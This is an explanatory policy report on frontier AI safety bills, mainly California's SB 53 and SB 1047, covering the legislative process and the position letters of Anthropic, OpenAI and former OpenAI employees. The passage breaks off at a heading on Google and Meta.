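# What AI Company Chief Executives Say About Frontier AI Safety Bills

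## What frontier AI safety bills require and how companies take a position

A frontier AI safety bill is a proposed law about the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time (frontier models) and the few companies that train them (frontier developers). These bills are usually meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks without human direction, or escaping its developer's control. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have worked on such rules since 2023, and members of the US Congress have drafted some. Frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, comment publicly on the proposals, sometimes in a letter from the chief executive.

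A developer's letter about a bill is useful to legislators because developers know more than outsiders about what a duty would cost and whether engineers could carry it out. Legislators also have good reason to be wary of it, because the developer would pay that cost. How much a legislator can learn from a letter depends partly on which provision the company objected to, whether the bill could still change when the company wrote, and whether the company filed a formal position or its chief executive only posted an opinion.

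### The usual provisions

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares six American state bills, a European code, a set of international commitments and a proposal by Anthropic, as of June 2026. All nine texts include four duties for developers: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing their models' dangers and taking measures against those dangers. The texts differ on other points, including who has to comply.

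Most bills set a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The common American threshold is 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies its full duties only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies above a bill's threshold face the cost of meeting its other requirements. The threshold is meant to give the public supervision of the riskiest models without burdening start-ups. Small changes to it make a large difference to how many models are covered. CSIS cites outside estimates from May 2026 that put three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between that and 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

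Companies also dispute the financial threshold. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's September 2025 staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, reprints a letter in which three trade associations argued that small firms can also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. That is a fair point about safety, but if legislators acted on it, they would also spread the cost of the law to smaller competitors of the associations' members.

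The safety framework is the developer's written plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The plan covers, for example, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Writing the plan takes staff time, but the larger burden is that the state can fine a developer that departs from it. The benefit is that outsiders learn what the company has promised. SB 53 is an example of a disclosure law because it lets developers choose their own safeguards and requires only that they publish their plans, follow them and meet reporting requirements.

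Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. The aim is to let officials respond in time to protect the public, but the company may have to report before it knows the facts and may give regulators evidence against itself. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline. An earlier draft of SB 53 counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights, but the September 2025 text counts such access only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone would not qualify under that heading.

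Whistleblower protection bars developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a danger or a breach of the law. It is meant to give the public early warning from the people best placed to notice a problem. Companies lose some control over confidential information and may have to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to CSIS, safety researchers commonly regard the measure as inexpensive and effective. There is disagreement about whom it should cover. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, but not contractors such as outside testers. The trade associations thought even this protection unnecessary because, in their view, general whistleblower law already provided it.

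Independent assessment means that a body outside the company tests the model or audits the developer. It is meant to give the public a check on what companies say about themselves, but the developer has to pay fees, open secret systems to outsiders and possibly delay a launch. State legislators have wavered on whether to require it. Illinois SB 315 does, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act only require a developer to disclose whether it used outside assessors. The Illinois bill also imposes duties and possible penalties on the assessors, which CSIS says could discourage the small research groups that now do much of this work.

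Liability rules determine who pays after a disaster. They rely on a standard of care, the level of caution by which a court judges whether a company is liable for harm. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, used the terms "reasonable" measures and "unreasonable" risk, which a judge or jury would have had to interpret case by case. Such a general standard prevents developers from calculating their legal exposure in advance. It is meant to provide the public with compensation and to make companies careful even about matters the statute doesn't mention, since they cannot meet the standard by completing a checklist.

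A few bills aim to ensure that a dangerous model can be stopped before it does damage. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have prohibited the release of one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Under such rules, a developer could lose the value of an entire training run or have to cut off paying customers. None of the newer California, Illinois, Michigan or New York bills that CSIS examined includes the shutdown requirement.

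Pre-harm enforcement lets a state seek penalties or court orders before any damage has occurred, and its extreme case is stopping a model. Under SB 1047, according to the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, and penalties would have applied even where a model only posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for repeat offences. The bill covered newly trained models that cost over $100 million, so the maximum for a first offence involving one of these would have been at least about $10 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

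Like SB 1047, SB 53 lets the state act before anyone gets hurt. The violation under SB 53 is a missing document, a late report, a false statement or a broken promise, and the state need not show that the safeguards were too weak. Under SB 1047, whether the safeguards were strong enough would have been open to dispute. So when a company objects to pre-harm enforcement, a legislator would want to ask whether it objects to the kind in SB 53 or the kind in SB 1047.

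### A bill's path through Sacramento

A California bill has to pass the Senate and the Assembly before it goes to the governor. In each house it goes first to one or more policy committees, which for AI bills usually include the house's privacy committee. Committee staff write an analysis that gives the arguments for and against the bill and lists its supporters and opponents. Legislators rely heavily on this analysis.

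A letter has the best chance of changing the text at this stage, but a company has less time than the letter deadline suggests. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2025 - 2026 Committee Rules* require letters by noon on the Tuesday of the week before the hearing, and amendments from the bill's author by noon two Fridays before the hearing. For a Tuesday hearing, a letter that arrives on its deadline is four days too late for the author's amendments in that round. A company that wants different wording has to talk to the author earlier, get the committee to propose the change, or try again at the next stage.

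Committees can rewrite bills. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's earlier *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis (2025) describes amendments that members considered in July 2025, which added a revenue threshold, the 24-hour reporting rule and annual outside audits from 2030. By September, a round of changes that staff attributed to opposition concerns had removed the audits.

A bill that costs the state money next goes to an appropriations committee, where there is less room for policy arguments. At one such hearing, the presiding legislator told witnesses to keep to the fiscal side of the bill, according to a transcript by CalMatters, a California news organisation. CalMatters' *How does the legislative process work?* says the committee puts expensive bills on its "suspense file", where many die, often with very little explanation. *Lifecycle of a Bill*, a guide by the advocacy group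 Housing California, says the committee can also ask for amendments, as can members when the bill reaches the floor. An ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly to pass.

The second house then repeats the sequence, so a company has another set of committees to persuade. If the second house changes the bill, the first has to vote on whether to accept the changes, and the text is fixed after that vote.

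What remains is the governor's decision to sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. The governor ordinarily has 12 days, but most contested bills pass in the last weeks of the session and get longer: CalChamber's *Status Update Report on Major Legislation for Business* (2026), by the California Chamber of Commerce, gives 30 September as that year's last day. A company that writes in September cannot get a clause removed. It has to say, or avoid saying, whether the bill as it stands is better than no bill, which is a harder question than the ones it answered in spring. (New York differs here, because the governor can negotiate changes with legislators after both houses have passed a bill, and they then enact these as a "chapter amendment".)

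Congress is much less predictable. Committee chairs can decline to give a bill a hearing, and most bills end that way. A bill that does advance usually needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and its text may end up in a far larger bill on another subject. A company therefore cannot easily tell which chance to change the wording will be its last. Federal law can also displace state law on the same subject, which is known as preemption, so a company may support a federal bill partly, or even mainly, because it would override state laws.

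### The forms a position takes

The most formal way to take a position on a California bill is to send a letter to the committee that will hear it. The sender can state unconditional support or opposition, as CalChamber (2025) did in a coalition letter headed "oppose" against AB 1018, a bill on automated decision systems. The sender can also choose "support if amended", which means it will back the bill if the legislature makes listed changes, or "oppose unless amended", which means it will oppose the bill until the legislature makes them.

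Two companies that ask for identical changes can be recorded very differently if one writes "support if amended" and the other "oppose unless amended." The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026) counts "oppose unless amended" as opposition but leaves "support if amended" off the list, although staff still read the letter and keep it on file. The Senate Human Services Committee notes neither position. The Assembly's privacy committee gave "oppose unless amended" its own heading in its September 2025 analysis of SB 53. Counting the names at the end of an analysis therefore tends to miss conditional supporters and may overstate how hostile conditional opponents are.

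Positions also go out of date, so a statement that a company opposed a bill is incomplete unless it says when. A letter refers to one version of a bill, but the Senate privacy committee assumes the position still stands until the sender files a new letter. The SB 53 analysis includes a warning that some groups may not have had time to respond to amendments from the week before.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Position letters are public records, but CalMatters (2026) reported that the legislature does not post them online, so people have to request them bill by bill, for more than 2,000 bills a year. Two Assembly members introduced bills in February 2026 to change that, but both bills died without a hearing (Cai, 2026, *California Lawmakers Reject Lobbying Transparency Bills to Explore Other Options*). Most readers therefore learn a company's position from the staff summary,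 which one former senator told CalMatters could be slanted, or from a letter the company chose to publish. Another former senator, Steve Glazer, said that the letters can help legislators find a compromise but that much influencing "happens in the shadows". A published letter may therefore show only part of a company's lobbying.

Many companies leave the letter to a trade association. TechNet (2026), which describes itself as a network of technology chief executives and senior executives, wrote to the Assembly privacy committee in January 2026 to oppose a bill on elected officials' personal data unless its author amended it. A legislator cannot tell from such a letter which executives agreed with it, or whether any of them read it. While the association opposes a bill, a member company can stay silent or speak more favourably about it in public. The committees require a coalition letter to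 name a responsible person for each organisation that signs, but an association counts as one organisation however many members it has.

Testimony is short. At a January 2026 hearing of the Assembly privacy committee, the chair allowed two witnesses per side and three minutes each, and everyone else could only give their name, organisation and position (transcribed in CalMatters, 2026). Unlike people who send letters, however, witnesses have to take questions.

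A letter to the governor comes after the committees have finished, so no committee analysis will summarise it or present the other side's reply alongside it. Op-eds and social media posts have no formal standing in the legislative process. They address voters, customers, staff and investors as much as legislators, and a post is especially easy to write and abandon. Either may still reach more legislators than the formal letter, and probably will if the chief executive is famous.

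### Who signs

*Position Letters*, the instructions of a California State Assembly committee, requires only that the person signing a letter have the organisation's authority to state its official position. A head of policy can therefore sign instead of the chief executive.

Who signs a company's letter about a bill affects what the letter commits the company to. A chief executive can usually decide to delay a model, pay for outside audits or pull a product from a state, subject to the board. A promise or threat about any of these is therefore more credible from the chief executive than from a policy director, who would need approval, and the company will find it harder to disown later. But policy staff are the most likely to have read the bill clause by clause, and they probably draft much of what the chief executive signs. The chief executive's signature is therefore better evidence of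 how much the company cares about a bill than of how well it has understood it.

It can be harder to tell whether an executive is speaking for the company than to tell the executive's rank. A chief executive who praises a bill in an interview or from a personal account may be stating company policy, a private view or something in between. Unless the company also files a letter, the committee has no official position from it to record, and the company's lobbyists can keep asking for amendments that the chief executive never mentioned.

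## Anthropic's two letters on California's SB 1047

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, wrote two letters about SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. In July, its state policy lead sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a "support if amended" letter requesting many changes. In August, after the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had made some of them, chief executive Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Both letters became public, so readers can compare the changes Anthropic requested with those it got.

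### What the bill required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, it focused on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before training one, a developer had to work out whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The bill itself, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, defined this as reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, which is hard to do before the model exists.

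Legislators changed the bill substantially before Anthropic commented on it. For instance, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing an exemption from some of the duties and placing the planned regulator under a new board. In its first letter, Anthropic commented on the 3 July version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

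That version covered newly trained models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, as well as any model made by fine-tuning one of them (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model's acts, under little human supervision, that would be crimes if a human committed them, and other harms of comparable gravity.

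Before training, the developer had to write a safety framework that gave "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of a critical harm. The framework had to describe specific tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill also required cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut models down, and it banned unreasonably risky releases. From 2028 the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year. A senior officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and the company had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

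The bill would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to receive these documents, issue guidance that developers had to consider, and, starting in 2027, update the computing thresholds. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to publish uniform prices.

The attorney general could seek a fine for any breach from 2026 onwards, even if no one had been harmed. A court could order a developer to change, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The August amendments reversed this, applying the harm, theft or imminent risk requirement to fines instead of court orders.

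### What Anthropic asked for in July

Anthropic (2024) addressed its letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee. Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, signed it. The legislature does not post such letters, so many people saw only a copy from the San Francisco Chronicle. Readers in one online discussion wondered whether it was genuine (*What’s the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*).

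Anthropic promised to support the bill only if the legislature made all the proposed changes. If the legislature made only some, Anthropic "may or may not" support the result. This commitment was weaker than the "support if amended" heading suggests.

Anthropic accepted that catastrophic risks were real and that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage them. It objected to the state deciding in advance which safeguards were good enough, when nobody yet knew what worked. As evidence, it said that its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the first product launch under the policy still revealed many ambiguities. It argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models would probably do worse, and that the agency's mistakes could lock the whole industry into poor practice.

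The alternative was deterrence. Each company would write and publish its own framework. The state could act before any harm only if a company failed to write, publish or follow a framework, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the framework's quality when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. A company with a poor framework would be more likely to have to pay, even if a terrorist using the model was also to blame. Anthropic contrasted AI models with laptops, because a laptop maker has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using one, while a developer can train a model to refuse.

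The Los Angeles Times (2024) described Anthropic's proposal as holding companies responsible for catastrophes rather than enforcing rules before any harm occurs. This summary is fair, but it leaves out the cases in which Anthropic would still have let the state act beforehand.

Several other requests follow from this one. If the state no longer set standards for frameworks, the Frontier Model Division would have little to do, so Anthropic wanted it eliminated. The company also worried that an agency with a vague mandate might follow a political agenda and end up hurting start-ups. Under Anthropic's proposal, an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, could raise the computing threshold over time so that the bill covered fewer models. Developers would publish a redacted framework instead of filing documents with the state.

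Anthropic wanted looser testing rules because a training run can last months and a developer cannot list every test beforehand. It was also concerned that the wording might bar a developer from giving a model to outside testers until the developer had tested it. The July text let a court order a developer to delete a model. Anthropic proposed that the developer instead keep a minimal number of copies in highly secure storage, since deletion would permanently destroy a very expensive asset.

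The whistleblower request is the one I would expect a legislator to hesitate over. The July version protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Anthropic wanted to cover only reports of false statements or of failures to follow the company's framework, because it feared that employees would leak intellectual property on thin pretexts. But under Anthropic's other proposals, each company would decide what its framework contained. The bill would not have protected an employee who reported that the framework was too weak if the company was following it, though existing labour law would still have applied.

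The remaining requests were narrower. Anthropic wanted to remove the pricing rules, which it considered irrelevant to safety, and the checks on cloud customers, which it said duplicated federal requirements. It wanted 15 days to report incidents because a 72-hour deadline could distract the people responding to them. It asked Wiener to remove criminal penalties, drop whistleblower duties for contractors (which it thought might extend to food vendors), and exclude authorised military operations from the definition of critical harm. It did not ask him to remove the annual audits.

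### How much of it the legislature adopted

Wiener agreed to amendments as the bill left the Appropriations Committee on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains them on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that favoured the bill. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the text that the California Legislature passed on 28 and 29 August. Amodei wrote a week earlier, so he may have read slightly different wording in places.

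| Anthropic's request | Text passed in August | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let companies decide what their safety frameworks contain | "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", but most of the list of required contents stayed | Partly adopted |
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing, ignored or misdescribed frameworks and imminent catastrophic risk | Fines against developers only after harm or an imminent risk; court orders available for any breach | Partly adopted |
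| Make the framework's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Included, with three related factors | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold | No division, but the agency sets thresholds, writes guidance and regulates audits | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of models with secure storage | No mention of deletion as a remedy, and none of secure storage | Partly adopted |
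| Relax the demand for precise, repeatable tests | Developers record repeatable tests before release instead of before training | Partly adopted |
| Remove the possible bar on outside testing | Exemption for training and reasonable evaluation | Adopted |
| Publish a redacted framework instead of filing documents with the state | Developers publish it and also send it to the attorney general | Partly adopted |
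| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the framework | Protection still covers reports of unreasonable risk at a law-abiding company | Refused |
| Remove whistleblower duties for contractors | Contractors need no reporting channel of their own but still may not retaliate | Partly adopted |
| Extend incident reporting from 72 hours to 15 days | 72 hours | Refused |
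| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Partly adopted |
| Remove checks on cloud customers | Checks stay | Refused |
| Remove uniform pricing | No pricing rules | Adopted |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Civil penalties only | Adopted |
| Exclude authorised military operations from critical harms and delete the catch-all | Neither change, though the duties give way where they conflict with a federal contract | Refused |

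Some of these marks are debatable. The fine-tuning threshold, for example, looks like a near-complete success for Anthropic, and the final text and Anthropic's formula do set the same dollar figure for a model that cost $100 million. But they differ for a model that cost $1 billion. A company that spends $20 million fine-tuning that model becomes a developer under the final text if it uses enough computing power, whereas Anthropic's formula would have let it spend up to $100 million before it became one.

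Amodei told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between Anthropic's version and the original. By my count, the legislature adopted four requests, partly adopted eight and refused four, which makes eight out of sixteen if a partial adoption counts as half. The exact match is luck, since splitting one request in two or reclassifying one would change the figure, and the requests differ greatly in importance. "The original" also has to mean the July version, because the bill had moved further from its February version.

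Enforcement is the most important item, and "halfway" there averages two quite different results. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explained that the final text allowed fines against developers only after actual harm or an imminent risk. The attorney general could not have fined a developer that never published its framework but endangered nobody. Anthropic had been willing to let the state act in that case (although it did not specify fines), so the legislature arguably gave the industry more than Anthropic had requested. The legislature was stricter on court orders. It dropped the July condition of harm or imminent risk, so the attorney general could ask a court to enforce any duty in the bill, including the duty to take reasonable care. Calvin's explanation was that such orders would still be hard to obtain, because California law already reserves them for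 wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

The final bill had stricter audit requirements than the July version, which would have started audits in 2028 and given auditors non-binding guidance. The final text moved the start to 2026 and required the Government Operations Agency to write binding rules by 1 January 2027, so developers might have had to commission their first audits before the rules existed. Neither Calvin nor Amodei mentions the earlier start, and Wiener may have changed the date after Amodei wrote.

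It is unclear how much Anthropic influenced the amendments. Wiener gave the company considerable credit, saying in a statement reported by Pluribus News that the amendments did not contain "100%" of what it wanted but addressed its core concerns. Calvin attributed the changes more broadly to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers, and the removal of the pricing rules to feedback from start-ups and larger companies. The table can show where the amendments agree with the letter, but not whether Anthropic caused them, because several groups were seeking similar changes.

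### Amodei's letter to the governor

Anthropic (2024) sent its second letter on 21 August, a week before the Assembly voted. Amodei signed this one himself. Its heading gives the bill's number without "support" or "oppose", and he presented the letter as a list of pros and cons to inform Newsom's decision. Fortune (2024) reported it as cautious support, and the wording doesn't justify a much stronger reading.

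Amodei put honest public safety frameworks first among the bill's benefits. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had frameworks, but some companies had none and others were vague about theirs. Nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its framework or its test results. Amodei thought that requiring companies to have a framework and be honest about it would be a major improvement with very little downside. The downside was small for Anthropic, which had already applied its own framework to two major launches. That experience makes the company a good judge of the burden, but also gives it an interest in imposing the same burden on competitors that had not yet taken it on.

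Amodei also wrote that companies would decide the details of the frameworks. This is only roughly true of the final text. For most of the required contents, the bill names a topic that the framework has to address, such as the conditions for a shutdown, and the company decides how to address it. But the protections described in the framework also have to satisfy the duty of reasonable care, so a company could not comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

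The next benefit he named was deterrence. The bill would have clarified the standard of care by establishing that a developer could share responsibility for others' foreseeable misuse of its model, and that its liability would depend partly on its framework. Under the final text, courts would have had to consider the framework's quality, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison would have given companies a reason to keep up with each other, because a company that improved its framework would make its competitors look worse in court. That pressure would have been much weaker if all their frameworks were poor.

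The last benefit was investment in safety research, which companies would have a reason to fund because courts would look at whether they had tried to understand the risks of their models. I would not give this much separate weight, because it is mostly a consequence of deterrence. If the threat of liability failed to change companies' behaviour, they would presumably not fund the research either.

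Among the bill's drawbacks, Amodei worried most about the Government Operations Agency. Its guidance on safety frameworks would not bind developers, but its rules would bind auditors, who would check compliance with the entire bill, including the requirement of reasonable care. The agency could therefore tell auditors to measure companies against its guidance, which would make the guidance hard to ignore. Developers would not have to accept an auditor's recommendations, but they would have to send the report to the attorney general, who could sue. Amodei's best understanding was that this would not bring back unnecessary pre-harm enforcement, but the ambiguous language concerned him. He did not oppose auditing itself, and elsewhere in the letter he named outside auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

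Amodei also listed court orders before harm among the bill's drawbacks, calling them "a vector for overreach". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, described the same power in its advisory as a way to make a developer fix an egregious vulnerability, or reduce an unreasonable risk before continuing to sell a model. Their disagreement depends on whether a judge could recognise an unreasonable risk before anything had gone wrong. If AI safety was as immature as Anthropic maintained, both judges and companies would sometimes get this wrong.

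The smaller items on his list were the checks on cloud customers, the 72-hour deadline and the breadth of the whistleblower protections. These correspond to three of the four refusals in the table.

Although Amodei gave no probabilities or sums of money, his argument was roughly that the bill was worth having if its benefits exceeded the damage from bad implementation multiplied by the chance of it. The benefits would follow from the text almost regardless of who was in office, but most of the serious harm would arise only if officials used their powers badly. Amodei thought the chance of that was low enough that the benefits would "likely outweigh" the harm. He was not certain, because the chance depended on ambiguous wording and on the conduct of people who had not yet started the work.

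He wrote that the burdens would probably be manageable if the executive branch took "a judicious approach to implementation", and he urged the government to concentrate on catastrophic risks and not use the bill for unrelated goals. Newsom could have influenced how audits were handled, because the agency belonged to his administration and he would have appointed five of the nine members of the board that had to approve its rules. He had much less influence over court orders, because California elects its attorney general separately, and he could not make promises for the next governor.

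The letter also depends on a view about timing. Amodei expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in as little as one to three years, and he doubted that Congress would act in time. Both points count against waiting for a federal law, but they are less decisive against vetoing the bill and passing a better one in California the following year. Amodei did not weigh that option, but he listed what he would want from any such law: transparency, incentives to make safety plans effective, and as little collateral damage as possible. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in September, could have used the letter either to justify signing the bill or to draft its replacement.

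### Whether Anthropic weakened the bill

Some safety advocates complained that the July letter asked the legislature to weaken the bill, and on enforcement they had a good case. Between July and the end of August, amendments removed from the bill the state's power to fine a developer when there was no harm or imminent risk, the specialist agency, the perjury penalty and the explicit option of ordering a shutdown. If Wiener had accepted every change the letter requested, companies would also have had five times as long to report incidents, and some employees with safety concerns would have lost the bill's protection.

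Relying on deterrence for this kind of risk also has problems. The damage from a mass-casualty event could easily exceed what a company is worth, and beyond that point a worse event costs the company nothing extra. Deterrence also works only if the company believes a catastrophe could happen. Anthropic presented it as an advantage that honest sceptics could decline, at their own peril, to guard against risks they did not believe in. But most of the peril would fall on people who had no say in the decision.

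But a legally binding safeguard is not much use if it is the wrong one, and Anthropic had some evidence from its own launches that choosing the right ones in advance was difficult. The amendments also strengthened the bill in places. The July text required developers to send their frameworks to a state agency, which would publish only summaries of the companies' compliance reports. The final text required developers to publish the frameworks, with redactions, which was Anthropic's idea. I think Anthropic's requests pushed the bill away from enforcement and towards disclosure. Whether that counts as weakening the bill depends on how much good the enforcement would have done.

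There is little evidence for the political defence of Anthropic's requests, which is that the bill needed them to pass. Anthropic predicted in July that a narrower bill would win broader support, and both houses did pass the amended version. But the Senate had already passed a tougher version before the Assembly began amending it in June. The amendments clearly changed Anthropic's position, but OpenAI still opposed the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), writing from Congress to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems" with the way the bill was constructed. Newsom then vetoed the amended bill. He might have vetoed the July version more readily, but nobody can tell from the letters.

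Two years later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that calls for binding federal rules, Amodei (2026) recalls that Anthropic concluded transparency was the right approach for the earlier period. This simplifies his position in August 2024, when he warned Newsom that transparency alone would leave companies facing only public disapproval and listed stronger incentives as essential. A footnote is closer in tone to the letters. In it he writes that minor items on a fixed list of safety requirements can consume 95% of a company's compliance effort while the list misses some of the biggest risks, and that a company can revise its own policy far more easily than a legislature can revise a law. He says he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 for these reasons. He also refers to both SB 1047 letters as his own, although Dempsey signed the first, and to the vetoed bill as a law.

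## The companies that opposed SB 1047, and the governor's veto

On 21 August 2024, the day Amodei wrote to Newsom, OpenAI sent Wiener a letter opposing SB 1047. Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had already objected to the bill, mostly for other reasons. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, announced his support for it on 26 August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message he rejected OpenAI's main argument but repeated some arguments that other opponents had made.

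### OpenAI's case for federal rules

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the letter. The letter mentions Sam Altman, the chief executive, only as the author of a newspaper article about sharing American AI technology with allies. A legislator could therefore take the letter as OpenAI's position, but couldn't learn from it what Altman himself thought of the bill.

Kwon's main argument in the letter, which OpenAI (2024) also copied to Newsom and the Assembly, was about national security. He argued that most of the people who understand the weapons threats covered by SB 1047 work for the federal government, in the National Security Council, the defence and intelligence agencies, and the US AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department. He said these agencies could also manage a crisis and its international consequences. Because experts are scarce, he expected weaker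 teams and more fragmented policy if California competed for them.

Kwon arguably understated this argument. To judge whether a developer took reasonable care against biological misuse, an official has to know which information would help an attacker, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. A state attorney general without access to it might pursue a harmless disclosure and miss a dangerous one.

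But the amended bill left the testing to developers and the auditing to private firms. California would have needed some experts to write guidance and audit rules, though probably too few to leave the federal agencies short of staff. Those agencies also had little power over developers. Kwon himself described the White House commitments as voluntary, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, which he said would back the AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and train workers. He mentioned no duties that they would place on developers, so the practical alternative to SB 1047 was, for the time being, no binding rules.

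His other argument was that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He did not estimate how many would leave, or write that OpenAI would. He accepted that states could legislate on narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Unlike Anthropic, which had requested amendments in July, OpenAI asked for none. OpenAI has since supported some state bills on frontier models.

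### Wiener's reply

Senator Scott Wiener answered the same day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He said that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill", and that the company therefore appeared to accept the bill's core duties as reasonable and workable.

Wiener's first claim is wrong as stated, because Kwon objected to the provisions that gave enforcement to the attorney general's office and created the Board of Frontier Models. But Wiener was right about the developers' duties, since Kwon did not call any test, audit, reporting deadline or shutdown requirement unworkable. A legislator who hoped to win OpenAI's support would have found little to amend, other than taking enforcement away from the state or dropping the weapons risks from the bill.

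Wiener's second claim doesn't follow from the first. Kwon wrote that OpenAI supported the intent behind "some" of the provisions, which doesn't endorse the rest. A company that thinks a state should not regulate a subject at all has little reason to list a bill's drafting faults, and may have a reason not to, since the bill's author could fix them and then ask for its support.

Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would, and noted that California had passed its data privacy law for the same reason. He also cited two former defence officials who supported the bill, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and Andrew Weber. Their support shows that national security experts disagreed about a state law, but it leaves Kwon's question about who would staff it unanswered.

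Wiener replied that companies could not escape the bill by moving their headquarters, because it applied to companies doing business in California. That is a good answer to the threat of relocation, but a weaker one to the possibility that companies might not release models in the state, which Kwon raised by quoting Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat. A developer would lose a lot of revenue by withholding a paid product from California, but much less by not releasing a free one.

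### The answer from former employees

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely. On 22 August they wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they called the company's complaints unconstructive and doubted that it had made them in good faith.

Their best point was that a state law would not stop the federal government from taking over later, because a serious federal law, if Congress ever passed one, could preempt California's. This weakens Kwon's case for waiting, although companies would still bear the cost of complying with the state law in the meantime.

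Saunders and Kokotajlo also wrote that OpenAI had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments made at the White House and at a summit in Seoul. If so, OpenAI could hardly claim that the work itself was too expensive. It could still reasonably object to the penalties, because a company takes a larger risk when a court can decide whether it has kept a loosely worded promise. Saunders and Kokotajlo thought the purpose of the bill was to hold companies accountable in this way.

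As evidence that OpenAI needed regulation, they cited an early release of GPT-4 in India that broke the company's safety procedures. Kokotajlo told The Markup that Microsoft had given the model to a few thousand users in 2022 without approval, and that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it. That is doubtful, because Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues wrote in the supporters' *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (2024) that the bill's computing threshold was above every model that then existed, which would exclude the one in India. The incident is still evidence that a developer may ignore its own rules.

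Saunders and Kokotajlo knew OpenAI from the inside and would not have to pay for compliance. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* that Kokotajlo had given up his equity to stay free to criticise the company. Both men had left in protest, however, so a legislator would not treat them as neutral. They went somewhat beyond the evidence when they wrote that Altman had called for regulation and now opposed it, because Kwon had signed the letter, although Altman was responsible for the company's position.

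### Google, Meta and open-weight models

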